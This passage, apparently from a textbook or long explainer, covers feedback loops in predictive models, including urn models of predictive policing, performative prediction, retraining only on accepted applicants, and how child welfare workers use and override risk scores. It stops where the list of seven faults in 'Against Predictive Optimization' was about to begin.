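In the interest-rate example, the lender's own rates caused some of the defaults that later led it to refuse a profitable group. This is a feedback loop, in which decisions change the data or people that later decisions are based on. A fault in the records does limited damage if an organisation fits its model only once, but with retraining, the results of one round's mistakes become training data for the next.

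### Five kinds of loop

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by what the decision changes. They reviewed 24 papers on the subject and found that five kinds covered all the examples. The table shows a lending case for each kind.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears | People from a group that the lender often refuses stop applying |
| Individual | The people themselves | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower's business grows |
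| Feature | Their recorded features | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | Their outcomes | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | The training data | The lender records repayment only for people it accepted |

Several loops can run at once. A single refusal might leave a gap in the training data and also discourage the applicant's friends from applying. A changed outcome becomes part of a loop only if the organisation uses it again, usually by retraining the model on it.

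Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as worsen it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users, who belong to two groups. In one version, both groups were equally interested in the item, but the platform's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recommendations led to new, accurate observations of what users liked, which corrected the records, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost vanished.

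Two other versions went badly. When users who didn't get a recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained, the second group shrank from 504 users to 89. When a recommendation itself made a click more likely, a model that started out unbiased learned to overestimate one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimate the other's by the same amount. The system eventually stabilised in all three cases, so an organisation can't conclude that its model is right just because retraining no longer changes it.

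### Why patrols can pile up in one area

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent the process as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose that a town has one officer and two areas. A patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in area A and on 11% of days in area B. The urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day:

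1. The police draw a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour.
2. They put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

With 10 balls of each colour at the start, half the patrols go to each area, so over 100 days the officer can expect to find 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B. Area B therefore accounts for 52.4% of the new records, which is its share of the crime. If the police sent 52.4% of patrols there from then on, the allocation would be correct.

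But the draws from the urn continue. Once B receives 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, because it has slightly more crime and now also more patrols looking for it. B's share of new records stays a little higher than its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B, even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

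However, area B would need about 37 years on average to go from 50% of the balls to 60%, and chance matters far more at first. If the two areas had identical crime rates, the urn would settle on a random split, and about a third of the time one area would end up with more than 61% of the patrols. The police could not tell from their records that the areas were the same.

The process runs faster when officers find more crime and the software discards old records, since new records then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two parts of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use and removing 1% of the balls from the urn each day. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 days the patrols converged on that area alone.

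#### Discounting what patrols find

The remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight when the police were more likely to be patrolling the area. Suppose 90% of patrols go to B, and the police keep a random 10% of the crimes they discover there and 90% of those they discover in A. Over 1,000 days, they would expect to find 99 crimes in B and keep 9.9, and to find 10 in A and keep 9. The kept records are in the ratio 11 to 10, the same as the crime rates. Weighting each record would achieve the same thing without discarding any, as in reweighting a lender's borrowers.

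With this change, the urn converges to the true ratio. Ensign and colleagues also applied the change to PredPol, a commercial system used by American police forces, by filtering the records it received without changing the software. Its predictions were still noisy, but they then fluctuated around the correct shares.

Many police records come from the public, who can report crimes even where no officer is present. These reports weaken the loop considerably. If the town gives reports and discoveries equal weight, and people report crimes at the true rates, the paper's formula implies that B will end up with 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when the areas differ more, which is also when a police force has the most to gain from prediction.

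The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to detect a given offence in either area. If officers make arrests in one area for behaviour they ignore in the other, arrest records will still be an inaccurate proxy for crime after the police have allowed for the number of patrols.

### A simulation in Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) drew the most attention to these loops. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crimes for every day of 2011. The algorithm predicts crime much as seismologists predict aftershocks, by raising the expected rate where a crime has just occurred. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

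Areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, while estimated drug use was spread across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

That result shows an algorithm reproducing skewed records, which can happen without a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac repeated the simulation for the same year, increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and including the added crimes in the data for later predictions. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

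Critics objected that drug users don't always take drugs at home, and that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. If extra patrols find extra crime, the algorithm will favour those places even if the initial records were perfectly representative. This is correct, but the size of the effect depends on the 20% figure, which was an assumption. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, also noted that the study "did not involve actual predictions" that PredPol had made for a police force.

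*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders did the research. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether the map showed areas chosen by an algorithm or by a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

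The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when it did not. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the target areas when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

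These results are good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed during the trial. They don't show that arrests were fair, since the analysts' choices may have been biased too, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The trial also couldn't easily have detected a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same places. If one day's patrols distorted the records, the distortion could have affected both the algorithm's later maps and the analysts'. To measure a loop, researchers would need to assign whole areas to one method for a long time and then compare where the patrols went.

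The Los Angeles algorithm was also less exposed to feedback than the one in the Oakland simulation. It predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using crimes reported mostly by victims. Arrests did not feed directly into its predictions. If they had, the doubling of arrests in its target areas would have produced much stronger feedback than the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they show a police force which data to avoid, and that a system with better data need not make things worse in the short term.

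Neither study shows what would happen without prediction software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recorded crimes. Hot spots policing had similar feedback problems, and on average it was less accurate and more biased. But bias grew faster with predictive policing, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the feedback loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, so the bias may not run in the same direction elsewhere as it did in Oakland.

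Semsar and colleagues also cite a simulation of Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rates. Using victims' reports removes one route for feedback, but the records still depend on who trusts the police enough to call.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model that makes such predictions. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution, D, is the same whichever model the organisation picks.

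This leads to two definitions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no higher than the error any other model would have on the data that other model would produce.

An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. Suppose two types of borrower are equally common and would default at rates of 60% and 40% if nobody acted on predictions. The lender charges people more if they look risky. Each percentage point that a prediction is above 50% raises the default rate by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

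The lender's first model predicts a 60% default rate for the risky type, and acting on this prediction raises the rate to 62%. A retrained model predicts 62%, which raises the rate to 62.4%, and the next model predicts 62.4%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 62.5%. The stable model predicts 62.5%, and acting on its prediction produces that same default rate.

The optimal model predicts a 66.7% default rate for the risky type, of whom 63.3% then default. Although this prediction is too high, the model's average squared error is 0.2333, slightly lower than the stable model's 0.2344, because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%, and a more extreme prediction pushes it that way. The model is optimal only in terms of the lender's prediction error. Risky borrowers are worse off under it than under the stable model, and both models leave them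 worse off than if the lender had not acted on predictions.

#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of soil. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the least curvature of the loss, and a large value means that the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

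Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. In the borrower example, the first prediction is 2.5 points from the stable value, and each round cuts the distance to a fifth, first to 0.5 points and then to 0.1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. When the loss also changes only gradually with the data, a small ε guarantees that the stable and optimal models are close.

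A lender can't look up ε, because it doesn't know how its customers would respond to models it hasn't tried. The theorem is more useful for explaining why some systems settle and others don't. It also gives organisations a reason to prefer small changes to a model over large ones.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a video would hold viewers for 5 minutes without promotion, and a platform promotes videos with high predicted viewing times, adding 1.5 minutes of viewing for each minute predicted. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives predictions of 5 minutes, then 12.5, then 23.75, growing without limit. If training includes a penalty on large predictions (regularisation) that halves each new prediction, the predictions converge to 10 minutes. Predictions for a better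 video, which would hold viewers for 10 minutes without promotion, converge to 20, so the platform ranks the two correctly.

The model is badly calibrated, though, because it predicts 10 minutes for the first video and people watch for 20. The ranking may also be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. If a video worth 6 minutes gains only one minute for each minute predicted, its prediction converges to 6, below the 10 predicted for the video worth 5. Hardt's general formulas allow for such differences and show that the stable model can then reflect more than merit.

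### Retraining only on people the model accepted

These results assume that the organisation sees everyone's outcomes. In October 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues showed how badly retraining can go when it uses only the outcomes of accepted applicants. In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type (x = −1), 10% are of another (x = 1), and all of them would repay.

The lender's model has a single parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. The model gives each applicant a score of θx and converts it into a probability of repayment. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0. When θ is 0, the model gives everyone a probability of 50% and the lender accepts them all. If θ is even slightly above 0, the lender refuses the 90%.

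Suppose that θ starts at 0.1. The model gives the common type a 47.5% chance of repaying and the rare type a 52.5% chance. The lender accepts only the rare type, and they all repay. Retraining on these successes raises θ to its maximum, because a higher θ gives the rare type a higher chance of repaying. If the maximum is 3, the model now gives the rare type a 95.3% chance of repaying and the common type a 4.7% chance, even though no member of the common type has ever missed a payment.

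If the lender could see everybody's outcomes, retraining would return θ to 0 in one step. The gap between the two results is always as wide as the range of permitted models. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so the missing outcomes cause the whole problem.

The example is deliberately extreme. With one parameter, the model can't raise its estimate for one type without lowering it for the other. A model that estimated each type separately would learn that the rare type repays, and its estimate for the common type would stay wrong but get no worse. Real models fall between the two because they use the same parameters for many kinds of people. The simulation by Pombal and colleagues, in which retrained fraud models wrongly flagged many older applicants, suggests that models with more parameters are also at risk.

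Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. The lender uses actual outcomes for the people it accepted. For each person it refused, it sets a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model against an approximation of the worst case in that range. They prove that each update then stays within a limited distance of the update the lender would have made with complete data. For a common type of model, the limit is proportional to

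share refused × average width of the range.

If the lender refuses 90% of applicants and has no information about how many of them would repay, this product is 0.9. If it has good reason to think that between 80% and 100% of them would repay, the product is 0.18. In the paper's lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The method's guarantee depends on the range being correct, which past lending or exploration can help establish.

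### How delay makes a model swing back and forth

Retraining can also make a system alternate between two opposite policies. Suppose 100 of the patients a hospital discharges each month have a 40% risk of readmission without home visits and a 20% risk with them. The hospital visits anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and outcomes take six months to arrive. It constantly retrains its model on the newest complete outcomes, without accounting for who was visited.

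| Months | Newest outcomes come from | Predicted risk | Decision | Readmissions among 600 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Patients without visits | 40% | Visit | 120 |
| 7–12 | Patients with visits | 20% | Don't visit | 240 |
| 13–18 | Patients without visits | 40% | Visit | 120 |
| 19–24 | Patients with visits | 20% | Don't visit | 240 |

For the first six months, the newest outcomes still come from people who left hospital before the visits began, so the visits continue. Then the outcomes of visited patients start to arrive. These patients have done well, so the model rates new patients as low-risk and the visits stop. The harm stays hidden for another six months because the outcomes arriving in that time come from people who had visits. Each phase lasts as long as the label delay.

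The hospital has 360 readmissions a year among these patients, compared with 240 if it had kept visiting everyone. Each model accurately describes the patients it was trained on. Unless the staff notice the pattern and override the model, half the patients will miss visits only because of when they fell ill.

Getting outcomes sooner would not solve the problem. With a delay of one month, the policy would flip every month, and half the patients would still go without visits. Training on all past outcomes instead of the newest would not help much either. The average in the records would hover around 30%, and after the first phase, the policy would flip at intervals of twice the delay.

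Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure and no delay. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 indefinitely, and no stable model exists. Their condition for convergence fails because a tiny change in the prediction, from just below the threshold to just above it, changes the outcome from 1 to 0. The threshold and the effect of the decision cause the swings, and delay determines how long each one lasts.

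The policy alternates only for patients whose risk is above the 30% threshold without visits and below it with them, a group that includes many of those who benefit most. Someone whose risk is 60% without visits and 55% with them always gets visits, and someone whose risk never exceeds 20% never gets any.

The hospital could stop the swings by predicting the risk each patient would face without visits, which is the untreated risk that Coston and colleagues estimate. The prediction would stay at 40% however well the visits worked. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) similarly shows that, under its assumptions, a model that predicts what would happen if nobody used the system is performatively stable, although it doesn't minimise the error on recorded outcomes.

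This remedy needs data on patients who didn't get visits. If the hospital visits everyone at high risk, it will have such data only from before the programme began, and the data will become less reliable as treatments and patients change. The hospital could collect new data by withholding visits from a few patients at random, but that is hard to justify once it knows that visits work. A compromise is to keep the old estimate and revise it only in response to outside evidence, such as results from hospitals that don't yet offer visits.

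### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

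The rule doesn't apply yet. Most of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. For stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and law enforcement, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the change covers most of the obligations in the Act's Chapter III, which contains Article 15. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

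Article 15 clearly applies to a fraud model that updates itself every night on its own decisions. A model that a lender's staff refit once a year may not count as one that "continues to learn", although its feedback loop can be just as strong. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't prescribe a method. Developers who want to show that they have reduced the risk will need to know how likely each case was to enter the training data, because corrections such as the one for police patrols depend on that probability. An organisation can easily record it when making a decision, but may be unable to reconstruct it years later.

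## How people use scores that predict a stand-in

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person who sees the model's score and may override it. Overrides affect which outcomes the organisation records, and so what a retrained model learns. They can also protect people from a model's mistakes, but good overrides are hard to tell from bad ones, because the person may be judging something other than the stand-in the model predicts.

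Child welfare hotlines illustrate the difficulty. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. An investigation may protect the child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic.

### Disagreements in which neither side is wrong

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county's tool uses past records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within 24 months and gives a score from 1 to 20.

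Sometimes the workers knew facts that the model lacked, which Guerdan and colleagues denote Z. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother, but the injury could not affect the score because the tool used nothing from the new report.

Workers may also have aims that the label leaves out, a problem known as omitted payoffs. The Douglas County teams decided against investigating four reports because social workers were already in contact with the family, or because the parents already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. The children may well have been at high risk, but a new investigation would have added little. Suppose that an investigation is worthwhile if p × b > c, where p is the probability of removal, b is the benefit of investigating a family heading for removal, and c is the burden on the family and the agency. If p is 30%, b is 10 and c is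 2, the worker should investigate, since 3 is more than 2. If a social worker already visits the family and b is only 5, the product is 1.5 and the worker should not. The worker and the model can agree completely about p, which is all the model estimates. (Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same issue in their bail study, where judges might have been pursuing aims other than preventing missed court dates.)

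People may also consider a different outcome or time span from the one the score predicts. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that nothing in the report suggested the boy was malnourished, that he had soap to wash with, and that he had eventually got home from school. The caseworker was judging his present care, while the score concerned his removal from home at any time in the next two years, so both could have been right.

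Workers can also be mistaken about what information a tool uses. Some in Douglas County expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive model to support decisions in a child protection system. State law requires the county to investigate reports alleging what the law defines as abuse. Workers decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and make up 85% of the reports in the study. Before the tool, workers could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but they had little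 guidance on how to use that history.

The tool turns these records into a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which had two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and the other whether someone would report the family again. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

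The county has since updated the tool several times. Rittenhouse and colleagues say it predicts the risk that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include child protection, court, jail and birth records, but not race.

Removal is a proxy label for serious harm to children, which is what the county wants to prevent. A removal enters the records only if somebody reports the family, an investigator finds a danger and a court agrees, so the records omit harm that nobody discovers. Courts also sometimes remove children who were safe. A second report is an even weaker sign of harm because it depends on what neighbours, teachers and doctors notice and choose to report. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that physicians are more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black and more likely to overlook it if the child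 is white. They also cite newer work suggesting that real differences in risk are probably a main cause of racial gaps in child protection.

### When the displayed score was wrong

People who use scores can err by following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or, conversely, by ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes (algorithm aversion). De-Arteaga and colleagues could look for both in Allegheny County because of a software fault. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores based on incorrect histories. The researchers compared workers' decisions on 11,802 reports with the displayed scores and with the scores the tool should have displayed. Most of the errors in the scores were small, but some were large.

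The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory category, up from 58%.

They did not follow the tool blindly either. They investigated 66% of the reports that it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that belonged in the mandatory category no matter how low its displayed score was.

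The investigations that followed supported the workers' judgement. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the agency opened a case after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, investigators don't see the scores, so they were not just repeating the tool's advice.

This is good evidence that workers can catch errors in a model's inputs. They could hear the call and look up the same county records, and they had learned to screen reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. Workers were also less successful with scores that were too high, and clearly resisted them only in the highest band.

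Catching a faulty label would be harder. Even the correct scores predicted removals and repeat reports, and if those records were skewed against some families, a worker whose decisions closely matched those scores could have been reproducing the skew.

### Overrides and racial gaps

A team that included Stapleton and Cheng reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with better data that the county later sent the researchers. The table shows the share of children investigated when workers had discretion, and the share under a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk.

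| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, but the racial gap would also have been larger as a ratio. Black children would have been investigated at 1.36 times the rate of white children, compared with 1.16 times when workers made decisions with the tool. Workers' overrides therefore prevented a much wider gap, but the gap stayed about the same as before the tool was introduced.

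Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The objection is fair for Allegheny, but the comparison would still matter to an agency considering automation.

Their own study compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the highest scores, where the tool usually recommended an investigation by default, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, or 65%. So the improvement seems to have come mainly from workers following the default, not from overriding it. The overall reduction partly faded in later years, but it lasted among the highest-scoring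 reports. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

The two studies are compatible because a tool can be more racially skewed than the workers and still make their decisions more even, if the workers use it selectively. The studies' estimates of the original gap differ partly because one counts children and the other counts reports, and they cover different years.

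Randomised trials elsewhere are better protected against other changes happening at the same time. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. However, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children in that child protection system were Black.

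Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk but changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

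### Scores that rarely changed a decision

The scores had much less influence on the teams in Douglas County. Caseworkers there discussed each report and reached an initial view before they looked at the score. If the score matched their view, they noted this and moved on without questioning it.

The teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One described a 12 as a "very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen displayed the predicted removal rate for every score. For example, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The teams could have decided to investigate above a certain rate, but they discussed only the score.

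When a score was surprisingly high or low, caseworkers usually explained why the tool must have missed something. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and in both the caseworkers chose to do more. After seeing a score of 16, one team reconsidered its plan to close an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 20, another team told colleagues who were already reviewing the child's case about a new allegation of sexual abuse.

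A regression showed no significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions. The estimate was imprecise, and its margin of error ran from a drop of about 60% in the odds of an investigation to a rise of about 80% for every ten extra points on the score. Still, if the workers and the model had been judging the same risk, their conclusions should have been related even if nobody had looked at the scores. The lack of a clear relationship suggests that the teams were deciding largely on something else, such as how serious the new allegation was.

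The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The contrast with Allegheny may also reflect how each county used its scores. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score. In Douglas County, the teams formed a view before they saw the score, and no score required them to take a particular action.

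### Why experience teaches little about when to trust a score

Workers could learn from experience which scores to override, but they rarely get the information they need. Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that before the Allegheny tool, the workers who screened reports did not find out what happened to the families, whether or not the county investigated, except in the very rare cases in which a child died or nearly died. A worker who hears about disasters that followed a closed report, but never about needless investigations, has good reason to investigate more often.

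Delay makes learning even harder. If a tool predicts removal within two years, a worker who overrides a score today can't check the prediction for two years. Eiermann and colleagues note that caseworkers tend not to stay in the job long, so many will leave before then. The tool may also change in the meantime. Allegheny County updated its first model in November 2018, 27 months after introducing it. By then, two-year outcomes were complete only for reports from about the first three months, and workers who had learned from them would have been applying those lessons to a different model.

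The county could give workers some feedback sooner, because Pennsylvania requires investigators to finish within 60 days. But suppose a worker receives 100 reports with high scores, investigates 60 and closes the other 40. The worker would then get results for the 60 cases in which they followed the tool, but none for the 40 in which they overrode it.

Some of the tool's apparent mistakes are visible immediately. A score of 1 for a child with a fresh injury looks absurd that day, but workers may not notice when a surprising score turns out to be right two years later. They could therefore come to distrust a tool that is usually right, or trust a bad one whose scores usually match their first impressions.

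### How overrides affect retraining

An override can also change what a model learns. In *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024) simulated a model that was repeatedly updated on the results of its own decisions. They used existing data on people in a setting that resembled loan approval. Continuous updating tended to reduce discrimination and improve economic results. But when people could override the predictions, they sometimes stopped a discriminatory model from correcting itself, and could make an initially fair model discriminatory. According to *Algorithmic Discrimination*, a summary of the project by the German research institute SAFE, retraining reduces bias only if the people involved don't keep discriminating.

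*The Terminator of Social Welfare?* (Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier working paper from the project, shows how the correction can work. The researchers used a game in which two players start with 10 units each. The first player decides whether to send their 10 to the second, who then decides whether to send 10 back, and the researchers double anything sent. If both send, each ends up with 20. If only the first sends, the first is left with nothing and the second has 30. A lender is in a similar position to the first player, since it gains only if the borrower repays.

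The researchers trained models to predict who would send money back, and used unrepresentative training data to bias them against women. Every participant had said in advance what they would do if accepted, so the researchers knew what rejected participants would have done. All the models seemed to perform equally well when judged only on the people they accepted, but the most biased ones caused considerable losses. Retraining on new results at least partly corrected the bias.

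The invented lender could interrupt such a repair. Suppose its model underestimates how likely women are to repay but still recommends 60 loans a month to them. Their repayments would gradually raise the model's estimates for similar women. If loan officers refuse 45 of the 60, the lender gets only 15 new records a month and needs four years to collect the evidence it could have collected in one. If the lender also counts the refused women as defaulters, as some banks count blocked applications as fraud in their fraud models, retraining will build the officers' prejudice directly into the model.

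Prejudiced overrides don't always have this effect. Rambachan and Roth showed that if officers accept only the most impressive applicants from a group they dislike, that group's repayment record can look unusually good.

Overrides can also give a lender information it would otherwise lack. Copus (*Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis*) points out that overriding a refusal creates a new outcome to learn from, while overriding an approval removes one. In simulations with data on parole, credit and law school admissions, human overrides of refusals made the new data significantly more useful for prediction. Copus therefore proposes letting people override only refusals. This resembles exploration, but the officers would choose applicants for reasons that may not be on file, so those applicants' outcomes would be a poor guide to the other applicants the model refused.

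In child welfare, where investigations produce most of the information, a rule equivalent to the proposal would let workers investigate families with low scores but not spare those with high scores. This would be unwelcome, because it would have prevented workers in Allegheny from closing reports whose scores were too high. An override that is right for the family can still leave a gap in the data. An agency can limit the damage by recording each override and its reason, so that developers don't mistake a closed report for evidence that the child was safe.

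### What counts as a good override

Researchers often judge an override by whether the recorded outcome later agreed with it. Suppose workers override high scores and close 100 reports. In the next two years, 25 of the children come to serious harm and courts remove 20 children from their homes, but only 15 children are in both groups. Researchers who judge the overrides by removals would count 20 bad decisions instead of the 25 they would count if they used harm. They would wrongly count 5 good overrides as bad and 10 bad ones as good.

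The decision to investigate also affects the label. A court is more likely to remove a child if an investigator has visited and found a danger, so an investigation can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. But if the investigator arranges help and the child can safely stay at home, the investigation will look unnecessary in the records.

Comparisons based on such labels can also reverse when the data are corrected. In their first analysis of the Allegheny data, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% versus 46.5%). With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%). The researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate, even at predicting the tool's own targets. They also objected to judging workers by those targets, since the workers were trying to do something else.

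A trial can measure an outcome that depends less on the agency's own decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in Grimon and Mills's experiment, access to the score reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries. Hospital admissions are also a proxy and miss most neglect, but a hospital can record an injury whether or not anyone investigated the family.

Guerdan and colleagues re-examined earlier laboratory experiments on how people make decisions with AI and found that only a small fraction had studied anything related to faults in the label. Many experiments have tested whether explanations or training help people use predictions, but few have tested what happens when participants have facts the model lacks, or when the label is wrong or leaves out something participants care about.

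Researchers could fill this gap with invented cases in which they set both the true outcome and the recorded one. They could train a model on records that understate one group's needs, see whether participants learn to override its scores for that group, and grade the participants' decisions against the true outcomes. They could also vary the feedback, because participants who saw only the recorded outcomes might learn to stop making good overrides.

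## Do these faults tell against using predictive models at all?

If staff can't reliably catch a model's faults, an organisation might do better not to use one. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that avoiding such models should be the default for decisions about individuals. In the paper, "predictive optimization" means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and basing a decision about them on that prediction. A bail tool that estimates the risk of re-arrest fits this definition. PredPol doesn't, because it is used to decide where to send police, not to make decisions about individuals. Software that applies fixed rules for welfare eligibility doesn't fit either.

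### The argument and the evidence for it

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Upstart, an American lending company, advertised full automation of 73% of its loans.
2. The same faults recur in system after system, and they undermine those claims.
3. Technical changes can't easily remove the faults.
4. The justification therefore fails, and a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids the faults.

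Wang and colleagues argue that, to be legitimate, a system must at least do what its developers promised, because the public accepted such systems on the basis of those promises. They don't offer a full theory of legitimacy. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they replace the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that these systems fail on their own terms, but they still want developers to carry the burden of proof.

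They list seven faults:

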